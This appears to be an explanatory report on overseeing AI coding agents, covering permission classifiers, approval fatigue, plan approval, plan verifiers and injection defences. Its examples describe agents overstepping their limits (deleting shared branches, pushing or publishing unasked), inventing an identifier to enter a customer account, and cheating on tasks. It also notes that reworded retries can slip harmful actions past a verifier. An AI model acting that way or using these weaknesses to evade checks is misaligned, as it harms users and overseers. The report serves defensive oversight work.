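A stricter harness might work better if it required the agent to show where the user specified each dangerous detail, rather than just find words that support the action. For the force-push, the agent would have to find words that name the branch and words that allow it to be overwritten. "Clean up the PR" does neither, so the agent would have to leave both fields empty, which would be a useful warning to the classifier and perhaps to the agent.

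Anthropic already holds users to much the same standard. To clear a block in conversation, the user must name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" has no effect unless the user also names the branch. An approval covers one action unless the user says it is a standing approval.

The classifier could match actions to permissions itself, instead of relying on the agent to do it. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a judge reviewing a finished session must list each change the agent made and state which of the user's instructions covers it, or that none does. In one example, the agent published a software package and pushed its version labels to the shared server without any instruction to do so. However, Anthropic tried to fix the consent problem by rewording the classifier's instructions and found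 no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks, which is a reason to at least test a list that the agent fills in.

A program can also trace where the details of an action came from without asking the agent. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a bill. The system records that the recipient must come from that bill, and blocks a payment of the same amount to an account that appeared somewhere else. With one model, on a benchmark of planted instructions, the share of successful attacks fell from 21.2% to zero, and the agent's task completion rate without attacks fell by 2 percentage points.

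Such a check would show whether the agent looked up "job abc123" or invented it, but not whether the user wanted that job cancelled. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent searched the cluster and picked the job with the most similar name. The name came from a real search, but the job could have belonged to someone else.

### A study of 1,053 testers

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on how carefully the user would otherwise review the agent's requests. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was a clear improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably worse for people who read every request carefully. In August it published evidence that few people read every request carefully.

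Users were by then approving 97% of permission prompts. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when people must approve many mostly harmless actions. A high approval rate alone does not prove it, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of actions if 20 in 10,000 were harmful. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which is stronger evidence because it shows they are willing to refuse when they do read. About half of active command-line users had also written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

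To measure attention to permission prompts directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

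| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. (Anthropic gives the totals and the figures of 800 and 6; the other cells follow by subtraction.) If the testers had reviewed only the commands the classifier let through, and had made the same decisions, they would have caught only six more, raising the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

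Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue also cannot explain why testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands when they had seen few prompts.

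The setting may explain some of that. The testers had no project of their own at risk, so they had less reason to read the prompt than someone whose own database was at stake. The dangerous commands were also clear cases, and the vendor had inserted them into unrelated work, so they probably stood out to a classifier that compares each action with the user's request. Overeager actions are harder to spot because they arise from the task itself.

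The study scored only dangerous commands, so it measured misses but not false alarms. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The only broad figure for false alarms is still the 0.4% from March, which Anthropic measured with an earlier version on its own employees' work. Willison accepted that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but noted that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

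Anthropic found a smaller difference in real use. Among sessions that its safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Also, the harm was graded by a model.

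In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. On 22 October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would make the same change on those plans the next week. Later documentation lists auto mode as the starting mode for Claude Code in the terminal and in the VS Code editor on every plan. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For most other actions, a person no longer approves each one and so has no chance to read a justification first.

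### Evidence without persuasion

Since March, Anthropic has given the classifier more information, but little of it comes from the agent. When the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic harmful actions, Anthropic responded mainly by supplying facts about the agent's environment, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Claude Code itself now also checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and gives the classifier the result.

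The same approach could go much further. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode, with an OpenAI model as the classifier, on their tasks that hid dangers in code, and 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. When they replaced the classifier with Caper, which shows the same model a command's observed effects, the figure fell to 6.9%. The agent could not have produced this improvement by justifying its actions, because it didn't know what the code would do.

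Not everything an agent writes is an attempt at persuasion, though. *Basic legibility protocols improve trusted monitoring* found that letting a model document its code made an automated reviewer less suspicious of harmless code. A reviewer can check such notes against the code, which it cannot do with a claim about what the user would have wanted.

An agent's reasoning can also help a monitor look for signs of bad intent. OpenAI's *Monitoring monitorability* reports that a weak monitor did better when it could read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic considers the two kinds of check complementary. The classifier can stop a harmful action even if the stated reasoning is innocent, while a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch a bad purpose behind an action that looks harmless.

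In auto mode, the agent can make some actions easier to check, but only through the command itself. For example, the classifier blocks a forced deletion when the target is a variable whose value it cannot determine. If the agent tries again with the actual path written out, the classifier may allow the command because it can identify what would be deleted.

Network access works similarly. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox have no network access by default, so the agent must list the hosts (the computers it wants to contact) in the command. The classifier reviews the list together with the command, and if it approves, the harness opens those hosts for that command only. The harness checks every connection against the list, so the agent gains nothing by leaving off a suspicious host.

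## Plans submitted to people for approval

With auto mode, Claude Code no longer asks people to approve most individual actions, but it still asks them to approve plans. A person can object to a plan before the agent has changed anything, and one review can cover a long task. How much protection this gives depends partly on what the harness does when the person approves the plan.

### How plan mode works

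The user turns on plan mode with a keystroke or by starting a request with `/plan`. The agent then reads files and runs shell commands to explore the project, but the harness blocks edits to the source code until the user approves a plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, the auto mode classifier normally reviews these commands. If auto mode isn't available, the user has to approve any command outside a built-in read-only set. None of these protections applies in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions.

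When it has finished exploring, the agent presents a written plan. The user can:

- approve it and let the agent continue in auto mode
- approve it and review each edit by hand
- choose "No, keep planning" and tell the agent what to change

The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it before the agent proceeds.

Approval ends plan mode and switches the session to the permission mode the user picked. The documentation doesn't describe any step that compares later actions with the plan. In auto mode, the classifier still checks each action against its rules and the user's messages. Anthropic's list of what the classifier receives doesn't mention approved plans, though a plan could reach it inside a tool call. If the user started the session with permission checks off, the approve option returns the session to that mode, so accepting a plan to rename one function also lets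 the agent run almost any command without a prompt.

An approved plan is therefore more like an instruction than a permission. Anthropic explains elsewhere that instructions in a prompt shape what the agent tries to do but don't change what the harness allows. The agent may well follow the plan, but the harness won't stop an action just because the plan left it out.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in another coding agent. The model that writes the plan has no editing tools, so it can't attempt a change. After approval, the main agent proceeds with full access to files and commands.

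In one mode, Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, used to treat an approved plan more like a permission. It asked the user again only before certain high-risk actions or when it needed to go outside the plan. Anthropic has since renamed that mode, and the agent now asks before each action.

### Why users reject more plans than commands

Users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinise plans more closely. This is plausible because a plan arrives at a natural pause, while permission requests repeatedly interrupt the work. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, of whom 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones and another 2 only when something risky or unexpected happened.

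People would reject plans more often than individual decisions even if they read plans no more carefully, because a plan contains many decisions and one objection is enough to send it back. If users objected to 3% of decisions, each independently of the others, they would reject 39% of plans that contain sixteen decisions (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39).

Users also tend to ask for plans when there is more to disagree about. xAI's guide to the same feature in its agent, *Plan Mode*, recommends it for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, and advises skipping it for obvious bug fixes. When developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* stepped in to correct an agent, their most common reasons were that it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Fewer (34%) cited a risky or destructive command. A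 plan can reveal a misunderstanding or a poor approach, which a request to run one command rarely does.

A rejection may also be an ordinary request for revision, because Claude Code users reject a plan and ask for changes with the same option. If users reject 39 of 100 plans and approve 61, they may have had 61 tasks and eventually approved a plan for each one. This probably accounts for much of the gap, but Anthropic doesn't say how many rejections led to an approved revision, or how it counts plans that users edited themselves.

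The rejection rate cannot show whether plan review catches dangerous actions. Suppose 10 of 1,000 plans contain a dangerous step. Users would reject 39% of plans if they rejected all 10 dangerous plans and 380 safe ones, but also if they approved all 10 and rejected 390 safe ones. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to plant dangerous steps in plans and count how many of those steps users catch. Anthropic ran a test like this with individual commands but reports none for plans.

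### Trust in plausible plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how people judge plans with known faults, though the faults were mistakes, not dangerous steps. The researchers recruited 248 people online to use an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The assistant's initial plan was correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct the assistant's actions as it worked, do both or do neither. The researchers asked all of them whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

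These are the results for the 63 participants who could neither edit the plan nor correct the actions:

| Task | Initial plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy euros and sell dollars | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
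| Book return flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, these participants distrusted 14% of the flawed plans and 13% of the correct ones, so their distrust gave almost no information about which plans were flawed.

The currency task is the clearest example of misplaced trust. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. The assistant could carry out only one action per step, so one transaction never happened. The credit card plan is weaker evidence. He et al. rated it as flawed, but the assistant succeeded in 78% of runs, so trusting the plan wasn't unreasonable.

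He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans misled people because they were clearly structured and covered most of what each task required. One participant reported mostly leaving the default plans alone because "they looked fine".

Letting people edit the plans helped little. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Their tutorial covered the rule about one action per step, yet the currency task still succeeded only 10% to 13% of the time. Their edits also lowered the average quality of correct plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. Among participants who could not correct the actions later, the success rate on the alarm task was 95% without editing and 75% with it. Editing also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

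Even good plans often led to wrong results, as in 235 of the study's 717 runs with a high-quality plan. For the trip to Japan, the assistant usually chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. When participants could correct its actions, the success rate rose from 6% to 23%. A reviewer who approves a good plan therefore can't assume that the agent will carry it out correctly.

GPT-3.5-turbo is far weaker than the models in current agents, which would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The participants were paid online workers whose only financial stake was a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. A developer reviewing a plan for a familiar project may well do better. But the mistakes a stronger model still makes may be harder to spot, which the study didn't test.

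### What people contribute to a plan

People may be better at adding what they know or want than at finding an agent's mistakes. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy a laptop charger. The agent plans to search Amazon, but the user knows that only the manufacturer's website officially sells that charger. The user can see from the plan that the agent lacks this information.

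Magentic-UI is a Microsoft research prototype of an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. It presents each plan as a list of steps that the user can edit before pressing "Accept Plan". Seven of the 12 people who tried it in hour-long sessions edited plans, usually to add personal preferences. This fits the idea that many of the rejections in Claude Code are revisions. Five said that the plans were wordy or put several ideas into one step, which was also the fault in the currency plan. One participant admitted being "quite lenient on the plans" because they didn't know exactly how the system worked.

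Mozannar and colleagues also replaced the user with a language model that had notes on how to solve each task. With this simulated user, the agent's success rate on a set of difficult questions rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. But the simulated user also helped during the work and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from better plans.

Magentic-UI guards against irreversible actions with a check separate from plan approval. It asks the user before any action that the developers have marked as always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and a language model decides whether to ask about doubtful cases. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They found that planning with the agent was only one of four kinds of oversight,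 along with setting limits beforehand, watching the agent work and reviewing the result.

### A plan that a reviewer can check

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that a plan submitted for approval should include the intended outcome, explicit exclusions, every file or system that will change, effects outside the project, and a way to recover. It also says that a plan should not "restate your request in longer form".

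Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up old branches on a shared server, the kind of request that an agent in Anthropic's incident log misread. A vague plan might be:

1. Review the branches on the server.
2. Identify those that are no longer needed.
3. Delete them safely.
4. Report the results.

This plan does little more than restate the request. The agent will choose the branches only after the user approves the plan, so the user can agree only with the aim. "Safely" is an unsupported claim, and an agent about to delete a colleague's unfinished work could have written the same four steps.

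Now suppose the agent finishes its investigation first and writes a more specific plan. (A commit is a saved set of changes, and `main` is the project's principal branch.)

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Targets | Delete `fix-login`, `invoice-pdf` and `tax-2024`, whose commits are all in `main`, and `old-search`, which has commits that are not |
| Exclusions | Keep `main`, all release branches and any branch with an open pull request |
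| Irreversible step | Deleting `old-search` could permanently lose three commits that no other branch contains |
| Recovery | Save the ID of each branch's latest commit before deleting anything |
| Stopping conditions | Stop and ask if a target has new commits or an open pull request, or if the server refuses a deletion |

The reviewer can check most of this in a few minutes. One command lists the branches whose commits are all in `main`, and the server lists the open pull requests. Deleting the first three branches loses little, because `main` still contains their commits. The reviewer can ask a colleague whether anyone needs `old-search` and approve the other deletions in the meantime. The saved ID helps recover `old-search` only until the server discards commits that no branch uses.

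The extra detail protects the user only if someone checks it. A false claim that `main` contains all of a branch's commits would look as convincing as a true one, and the currency plan had a tidy structure too. A program could also compare each deletion with the list of targets.

In Claude Code, it also matters who writes the exclusions. If the user writes "don't touch the release branches" in a message, the classifier treats this as a reason to block any action that would touch them. The agent can't lift the restriction by deciding that some condition has been met. Anthropic doesn't document the same effect for a line in an approved plan.

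By default, the classifier blocks an agent from deleting lasting resources that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name, which probably includes branches on a shared server. It would therefore help if a user who approves the specific plan also sent a message such as "Delete `fix-login`, `invoice-pdf` and `tax-2024` on the server, and don't touch the release branches." The classifier could then compare each deletion with the user's own words. The harness may drop that message when it shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any restriction that must hold.

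### When the agent learns something new

Suppose the user approves deleting the first three branches, and the agent then finds that a colleague added two commits to `invoice-pdf` that morning. The specific plan requires the agent to stop and ask, whereas under the vague plan it would decide for itself whether the branch was still needed, and the user might learn of the decision only from the final report.

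Agents differ in whether they return to planning when a plan no longer fits the facts. Claude Code's documentation describes no automatic return to plan mode in this case, so the user has to switch back. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, although it still asks them when the user's prompt explicitly relies on it doing so. Repeating the stopping conditions in the request is therefore safer.

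In Magentic-UI, the lead agent repeatedly assesses whether it needs a new plan and, if so, drafts one for the user to approve. This lets the user decide again, but only if the agent recognises that the old plan no longer works. Participants in the study by He and colleagues had no chance to approve a new plan once the assistant had started work, so they couldn't add a step for the missing currency transaction even if they noticed the problem.

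Many developers want to know when an agent changes its plan. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that 59% of those who had stepped in because an agent did more than they asked wanted it to check in when it departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the others. But three of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI found it excessive to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves. Three also wanted changes to the plan to be easier to see.

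A reasonable compromise would be for the agent to ask again only when a revision adds a target, removes an exclusion or introduces an irreversible step, and to show the user only that change. The agent could then drop `invoice-pdf` from the list without asking again, since it would be deleting less, and mention the change in the final report. If it found another old branch that seemed safe to delete, it would have to ask.

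## Checking each step automatically against a plan

Few people who approve a plan will watch every action that follows, but a program or a second model can check each action before it runs. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the downsides of one such check on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves airline or online shop customers, who are simulated by another language model. The agent can look up and change database records, and it has to follow written rules, such as confirming the customer's identity before changing a booking. A task counts as complete if the database ends up in the right state, even if the agent broke a rule on the way.

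### A one-step plan on every turn

In the version with a check, the same model plays three roles on each turn of the conversation:

- The planner describes the next step in plain words, such as "Ask for email".
- The actor turns that step into a message or a tool call.
- The verifier approves the proposal, or rejects it with the name of a rule and a reason.

After a rejection, the actor receives the reason and tries again. If the verifier rejects three proposals in one turn, the harness runs the last one anyway so that the conversation can continue. This is acceptable in an experiment that counts the resulting violations, but a real product would have to stop.

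In one airline task, a customer claimed to have booked a flight ten hours earlier and asked for a full refund. The planner wrote "Process full refund for the reservation." The verifier rejected the refund under the cancellation policy because the records showed an uninsured basic-economy ticket booked more than 24 hours earlier. The agent then explained the rule and eventually transferred the customer to a human.

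The refund matched the plan, so a verifier that checked only whether actions followed the plan would have approved it. The verifier in this study received the plan and was told to review the action on that basis, but the grounds for rejection listed in its instructions concerned policy. One version had only general policy rules, and another also had the procedural rules of the airline or shop. In practice, the verifier mostly tested compliance with policy. Sah and colleagues do not report how many rejections were for departing from the plan. The plan also placed few limits on the agent, because the planner wrote a new step on every turn and could drop its earlier intentions without the verifier objecting.

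### The tax and what it bought

The study used 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks, with three runs of each task in every set-up, and two fairly small models. GPT-OSS-20B had up to 15 turns per task and GLM-4-9B had up to 30. These are the airline results, with the version of the verifier that had the procedural rules:

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Completed without a violation | Model calls per task | Tokens per task |
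|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B alone | 22.7% | 0.0% | 11.6 | 32,500 |
| GPT-OSS-20B with planner and verifier | 23.3% | 0.0% | 25.0 | 90,100 |
| GLM-4-9B alone | 28.7% | 0.7% | 18.0 | 58,300 |
| GLM-4-9B with planner and verifier | 25.3% | 4.7% | 29.7 | 128,700 |

The "verifier tax" is the extra conversation and computing that the checking requires. Across all the set-ups, adding a planner and a verifier multiplied the number of model calls by 1.6 to 2.2 and the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) by 2.0 to 2.8. Tokens rise faster than calls because each call rereads a history that now includes the plans and the verifier's comments. The agent also started more slowly. After five turns, GPT-OSS-20B had completed 16.0% of the airline tasks when working alone and 9.3% with the verifier, although the gap had almost closed by turn 15.

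A planner and a verifier add calls even when the verifier approves everything, and the comparison adds both components at once. The figures therefore don't show how much overhead the verifier adds by itself, or how much of the total overhead comes from wrong rejections.

The verifier added little safety. With it, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21.5% of the shop tasks, but only 0.6% without a violation. Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of this model's rule-breaking calls in the shop, and they attribute the poor result to the agent's inability to find a permitted alternative. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures. The harness forced through a rejected action in only 28 of the 1,980 runs that had a verifier, so the verifier must have approved most of the violations in the final count.

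The most common violation was an invented identifier. In one shop task without a verifier, the customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent searched for a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and gained access to an account. The verifier would probably have approved this search, because its instructions require it to approve any tool that searches for a customer. The study proposes a program that would check each identifier and reject any that the agent did not get from an earlier step.

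Both models are much weaker than those in current commercial agents, so the low completion rates may not carry over to those agents. The extra calls are more likely to carry over, because any design with a separate planner and verifier needs them.

### How false blocks add up

A longer task gives a verifier more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly blocks each harmless step with probability f, independently of the other steps, then a task of n harmless steps has no false blocks with probability (1 − f)ⁿ.

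| Chance of a false block per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 96% | 82% | 67% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 8.5% | 41% | 1% | 0.01% |

The first row uses the rate that Anthropic reported for its complete reviewer, and the last row uses the rate for the first stage alone. Even the lower rate, though small for a single action, interrupts one in three 100-step tasks.

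In practice, a verifier that misclassifies one kind of command tends to block it every time, so false blocks are concentrated in fewer tasks than they would be if they were independent. The average number of false blocks per task is still n × f.

The formula also helps compare published rates, because some studies count false alarms per action and others count them per run. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites monitors that raised an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs. If we assume, for illustration, that each run had 50 steps, the rate per step would be about 0.7%.

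A false block does much less harm if the agent can recover from it. If the agent gets past a share r of false blocks, by correcting the call or finding another route, the chance that no false block ends the task is (1 − f(1 − r))ⁿ, where f is the chance of a false block at each step and n is the number of steps. With f = 2% and n = 50, an agent that recovers from four false blocks in five has an 82% chance, compared with 36% if every false block ends the task. A task of this length has one false block on average, so recovery usually takes one more proposal and one more review. Recovery takes more computation towards the end of a long task, when the model has more history to reread.

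How often agents recover from rejections is less certain. In the customer-service study, fewer than 5% of rejections were followed by another in the same turn. In runs without tool errors, the agent completed 18.7% of tasks when the verifier rejected something and 21.3% when it rejected nothing. The comparison is imperfect because harder tasks may lead to more rejections, but it suggests that one rejection seldom caused a task to fail. The agent completed only one of the 28 tasks in which the verifier rejected three proposals in a row. The verifier gave the same reason each time, so more retries would hardly have helped.

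Coding agents may give up more easily. *AgentGuard* (2026), which adds learned rules to a coding agent, found that 55 of 300 runs lost useful work, mainly because the agent, once blocked, abandoned a task it could have finished.

Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get past the verifier. If a verifier misses 17% of harmful actions and judges each attempt independently, at least one of three attempts will get through 43% of the time. An agent that repeats an identical request would probably get the same answer, so its success rate would be lower, but an agent that rewords its request might reach 43%. Codex and Claude Code limit repeated denials, which reduces this risk but also cuts off some honest retries.

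### When leaving the plan is a warning

A check against a plan can err by flagging a harmless departure from the plan or by passing a harmful action that the plan contains.

Harmless departures from plans are very common. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents carried out every step of their own plans in order, allowing extra actions in between. They did so in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark (simulated household tasks, web browsing or bug fixing). Agents followed longer plans less often. When browsing the web, the model DeepSeek-V4 followed 39% of plans with four or five steps and 6% of plans with more than ten.

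These were ordinary tasks with no attacker, so if every skipped or reordered step had raised an alarm, almost all the alarms would have been false. If 70% of harmless runs depart from their plans, seeing a departure multiplies the odds that a run is harmful by at most 1.4 (100% divided by 70%), even if every harmful run departs too.

People also disagree about what counts as a departure from the plan. Oota and colleagues had two people judge 100 runs and compared their judgments with the automatic checker's. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement, the checker's agreement with the two people was 0.31 and 0.34, and the two people's agreement with each other was only 0.35.

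Some departures from a plan improve the work. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent whose developers had given it a plan: find the bug, reproduce it, fix it and test the fix. One model, GPT-5 mini, often skipped reproducing easy bugs. Two models ran the project's existing tests, which helped to check the fix even though the plan didn't mention them. Agents with the standard plan fixed more bugs than agents without one. But when the researchers removed a useful step from the plan, agents did worse than with no plan, so strictly enforcing a poor plan could do damage.

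A checker can reduce the first error by judging what kind of departure it has found. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) presents AuthGraph, a system in which a separate planner sees only the user's request and the list of tools. Instructions planted in an email or web page cannot reach this planner, so they cannot change the plan. If the agent departs from the plan, a model decides whether the agent has added a harmless step, skipped one harmlessly or done something suspicious.

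In their example, a user asks the agent to book a flight and a hotel for a conference, and an attacker has tampered with a hotel listing. AuthGraph handles three of the agent's actions as follows:

- It allows a look at the calendar, which isn't in the plan but fits the task.
- It blocks a visit to a web page named in the hotel listing, which has nothing to do with the booking.
- It blocks the flight booking, although booking a flight is in the plan, because the flight code came from the hotel listing and not from the flight search.

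The last check traces a detail to its source, as ToolFence does, so it catches what a plan that names only tools would miss. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks with GPT-4o, AuthGraph cut the attack success rate from 39% to 2%, while the completion rate without attacks fell only from 53% to 51%. CaMeL, a stricter defence that fixes in advance how data may flow between tools, stopped every attack in the same tests, but the agent completed none of the tasks. AuthGraph is more flexible, but on a simpler benchmark it used about four times as many tokens as the agent alone and nearly doubled the running time.

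AuthGraph would not catch a plan that is harmful from the start. In the earlier example of old branches, the agent might choose to delete one that holds a colleague's unfinished work. The plan allows deletions, and the branch's name came from the server's list, so both checks pass. To stop the deletion, the plan itself has to be checked against a policy, as the verifier did with the refund, or reviewed by a person before the work starts.

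A plan can still help with harm that builds up over several steps. *StepGuard* (2026) studied a guard that judges one step at a time and attributed 47 of the guard's 268 misses to risks of this kind. A reviewer who sees all the steps listed together in a plan has a better chance of noticing such risks.

Most departures from a plan are harmless, so a departure is a better reason to review the step than to block it. Steps that act on a target the plan didn't list, or do something it ruled out, deserve the closest review.

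### Asking a person only at some steps

A verifier that can only approve or reject works poorly when an action may be fine but the user's wishes are unclear. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to choose between executing an action, asking a person and refusing. The model reads the user's request, the earlier actions and their results, the proposed action, and any stored notes about the user's preferences. If it chooses to ask, it also writes the question. The agent doesn't have to supply a plan or a justification.

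The training labels follow fourteen patterns:

| Decision | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Execute | Reading; one limited change; a change whose target an earlier step has settled; a routine change that may break links |
| Ask | A missing detail, such as the amount of a payment; unclear authority; an irreversible, high-impact action; a target that fits several objects; an assumption that nobody has checked |
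| Refuse | Leaking data; tampering with audit records; stealing credentials; harming a named person; disabling a service |

Safety Sentry assigns a probability to each decision. If refusal is the most probable, it refuses. Otherwise it calculates

q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

and executes the action only if q reaches a threshold. Suppose the probabilities are 60% for executing, 35% for asking and 5% for refusing. Then q is 0.63, so Safety Sentry asks if the threshold is 0.68, as in the main test, but executes if it is 0.5. An operator can raise the threshold for a password manager and lower it for a ticketing system without retraining the model. Changing the threshold never overrides a refusal.

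| Measured error | Services seen in training, plus public benchmarks | Email service not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Asked when it should have executed | 5.1% | 16.5% |
| Executed when it should have asked | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| Failed to refuse when it should have | 7.3% | 6.5% |

On the email service, Claude Opus 4.7, a much larger model without this training, asked unnecessary questions less often (11.5%) but missed necessary ones more often (20.5%).

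Two language models assigned the labels, and Chen and colleagues settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. The errors therefore measure departures from the fourteen patterns, not from what users would have wanted. One pattern calls for the agent to ask before an irreversible action even when the user has already authorised it, which some users would find needless.

At the 5.1% rate, a task with 50 harmless steps would produce between two and three needless questions on average, and only about 7% of such tasks would have none. At 16.5%, the average would be about eight questions. This is far better than 50 approvals, but still a burden. The rate may be lower in everyday use, because the test set contains many risky steps and only 38% of its steps should run without a question.

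Sending fewer steps to the guard would help more. If a fixed rule allowed 40 reading steps and Safety Sentry judged the other ten with the same error rate, it would ask one needless question every two tasks on average, and about 60% of tasks would have none. The real gain would probably be smaller, because reading steps are easier to judge, so the error rate on the remaining ten would be higher. With Codex's filtering, at most 7 of the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's example were false blocks. At that rate, about 97% of 50-step tasks would have none.

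Filtering also saves computing time. Safety Sentry took 1.57 seconds to review a step, while the agent took 3.75 seconds to produce one. Asking a person less often doesn't reduce this review time if the guard still reviews every step.

The study didn't test how people answer the questions. Fewer prompts may not be enough to make people careful, since testers in Anthropic's study missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. The form of the question probably matters too, because a person can say yes to "Delete this account permanently?" without thinking, but has to think to say which of two files the agent should share.

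Uncertain steps and irreversible steps may also need different treatment. The rate of missed questions counts a missed question about an ambiguous file name the same as one about a large payment. A model like Safety Sentry is well suited to detecting ambiguity, which depends on context, and an occasional miss there is often easy to correct. For the few actions that nobody can undo, a fixed rule that the agent must always ask, like the one in Magentic-UI, adds few questions and doesn't depend on the model detecting the danger.

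## EPISTEME: a declared type and reason for every command

EPISTEME, a prototype coding agent from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, requires a statement about every command immediately before it runs, whereas a plan is written earlier, often before the agent knows the facts. The harness then compares the statement with what the command did to the files. Bobadilla and colleagues wanted to turn what agents say about their actions into checkable claims. In their experiment, however, nearly all the cheating was detected because the agents openly admitted it.

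### Seven types and a reason

An ordinary shell tool takes one argument, the command. EPISTEME's shell tool requires two more, a type and a reason. The type must be one of seven:

| Type | Purpose | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| `collect-info` | Looking at things without changing them | A change to any file |
| `test-hypothesis` | An experiment to confirm or refute a belief | A change to any file |
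| `verify` | Repeating a known check on finished work | A change to any file |
| `setup` | Preparing the environment | Nothing that the paper describes |
| `change-state` | A lasting change that is part of the result | Nothing that the paper describes |
| `revert` | Undoing an earlier change that proved wrong | A change to a file that no earlier `change-state` call changed |
| `cleanup` | Removing temporary files the agent created | Creating or modifying a file, or deleting one the agent did not create |

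The type depends on the agent's purpose as well as on the command. An agent that runs the tests to check its theory about a bug should declare `test-hypothesis`. If it runs the same tests to confirm a finished repair, it should declare `verify`. Someone who saw only the command couldn't tell which type was right. The harness can't check this either, because neither run should change a file.

The reason is free text and should state the agent's intent instead of describing the command. The harness rejects a call if its type is missing or not on the list, or if its reason has fewer than 20 characters. Instead of running the command, it sends the agent an error that identifies the problem, and it records the attempt in the journal. "Make the tests pass." has exactly 20 characters, so the harness would accept it as the reason for almost any command in a task about failing tests.

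The tools for reading, writing and editing files require the agent to give a reason but not a type. The harness assigns `collect-info` to every read and `change-state` to every write or edit. If the agent uses an editing tool to switch off a test as an experiment, the journal records the edit as `change-state`. Because the agent didn't declare that type, it has made no claim about the type that evidence could contradict.

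Bobadilla and colleagues believe that theirs is the first harness to require a justification for every tool call, but typed declarations also exist elsewhere. *Security*, part of the documentation for the open-source coding agent OpenHands, describes a required field in which the agent labels the risk of its own call. By default, the harness asks the user before it runs a call labelled high-risk. The documentation doesn't describe any later comparison of the label with what the action did. It warns that attackers can manipulate the model that supplies the label, and OpenHands offers additional checks that don't depend on a model's judgement.

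Another option is to label the tool itself. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) has each tool's definition state once whether the tool only calculates, reads, makes a correctable change or makes an irreversible one. This suits a calendar tool that always does the same kind of thing. A shell can do all four, so each command needs its own label.

### The journal entry for one command

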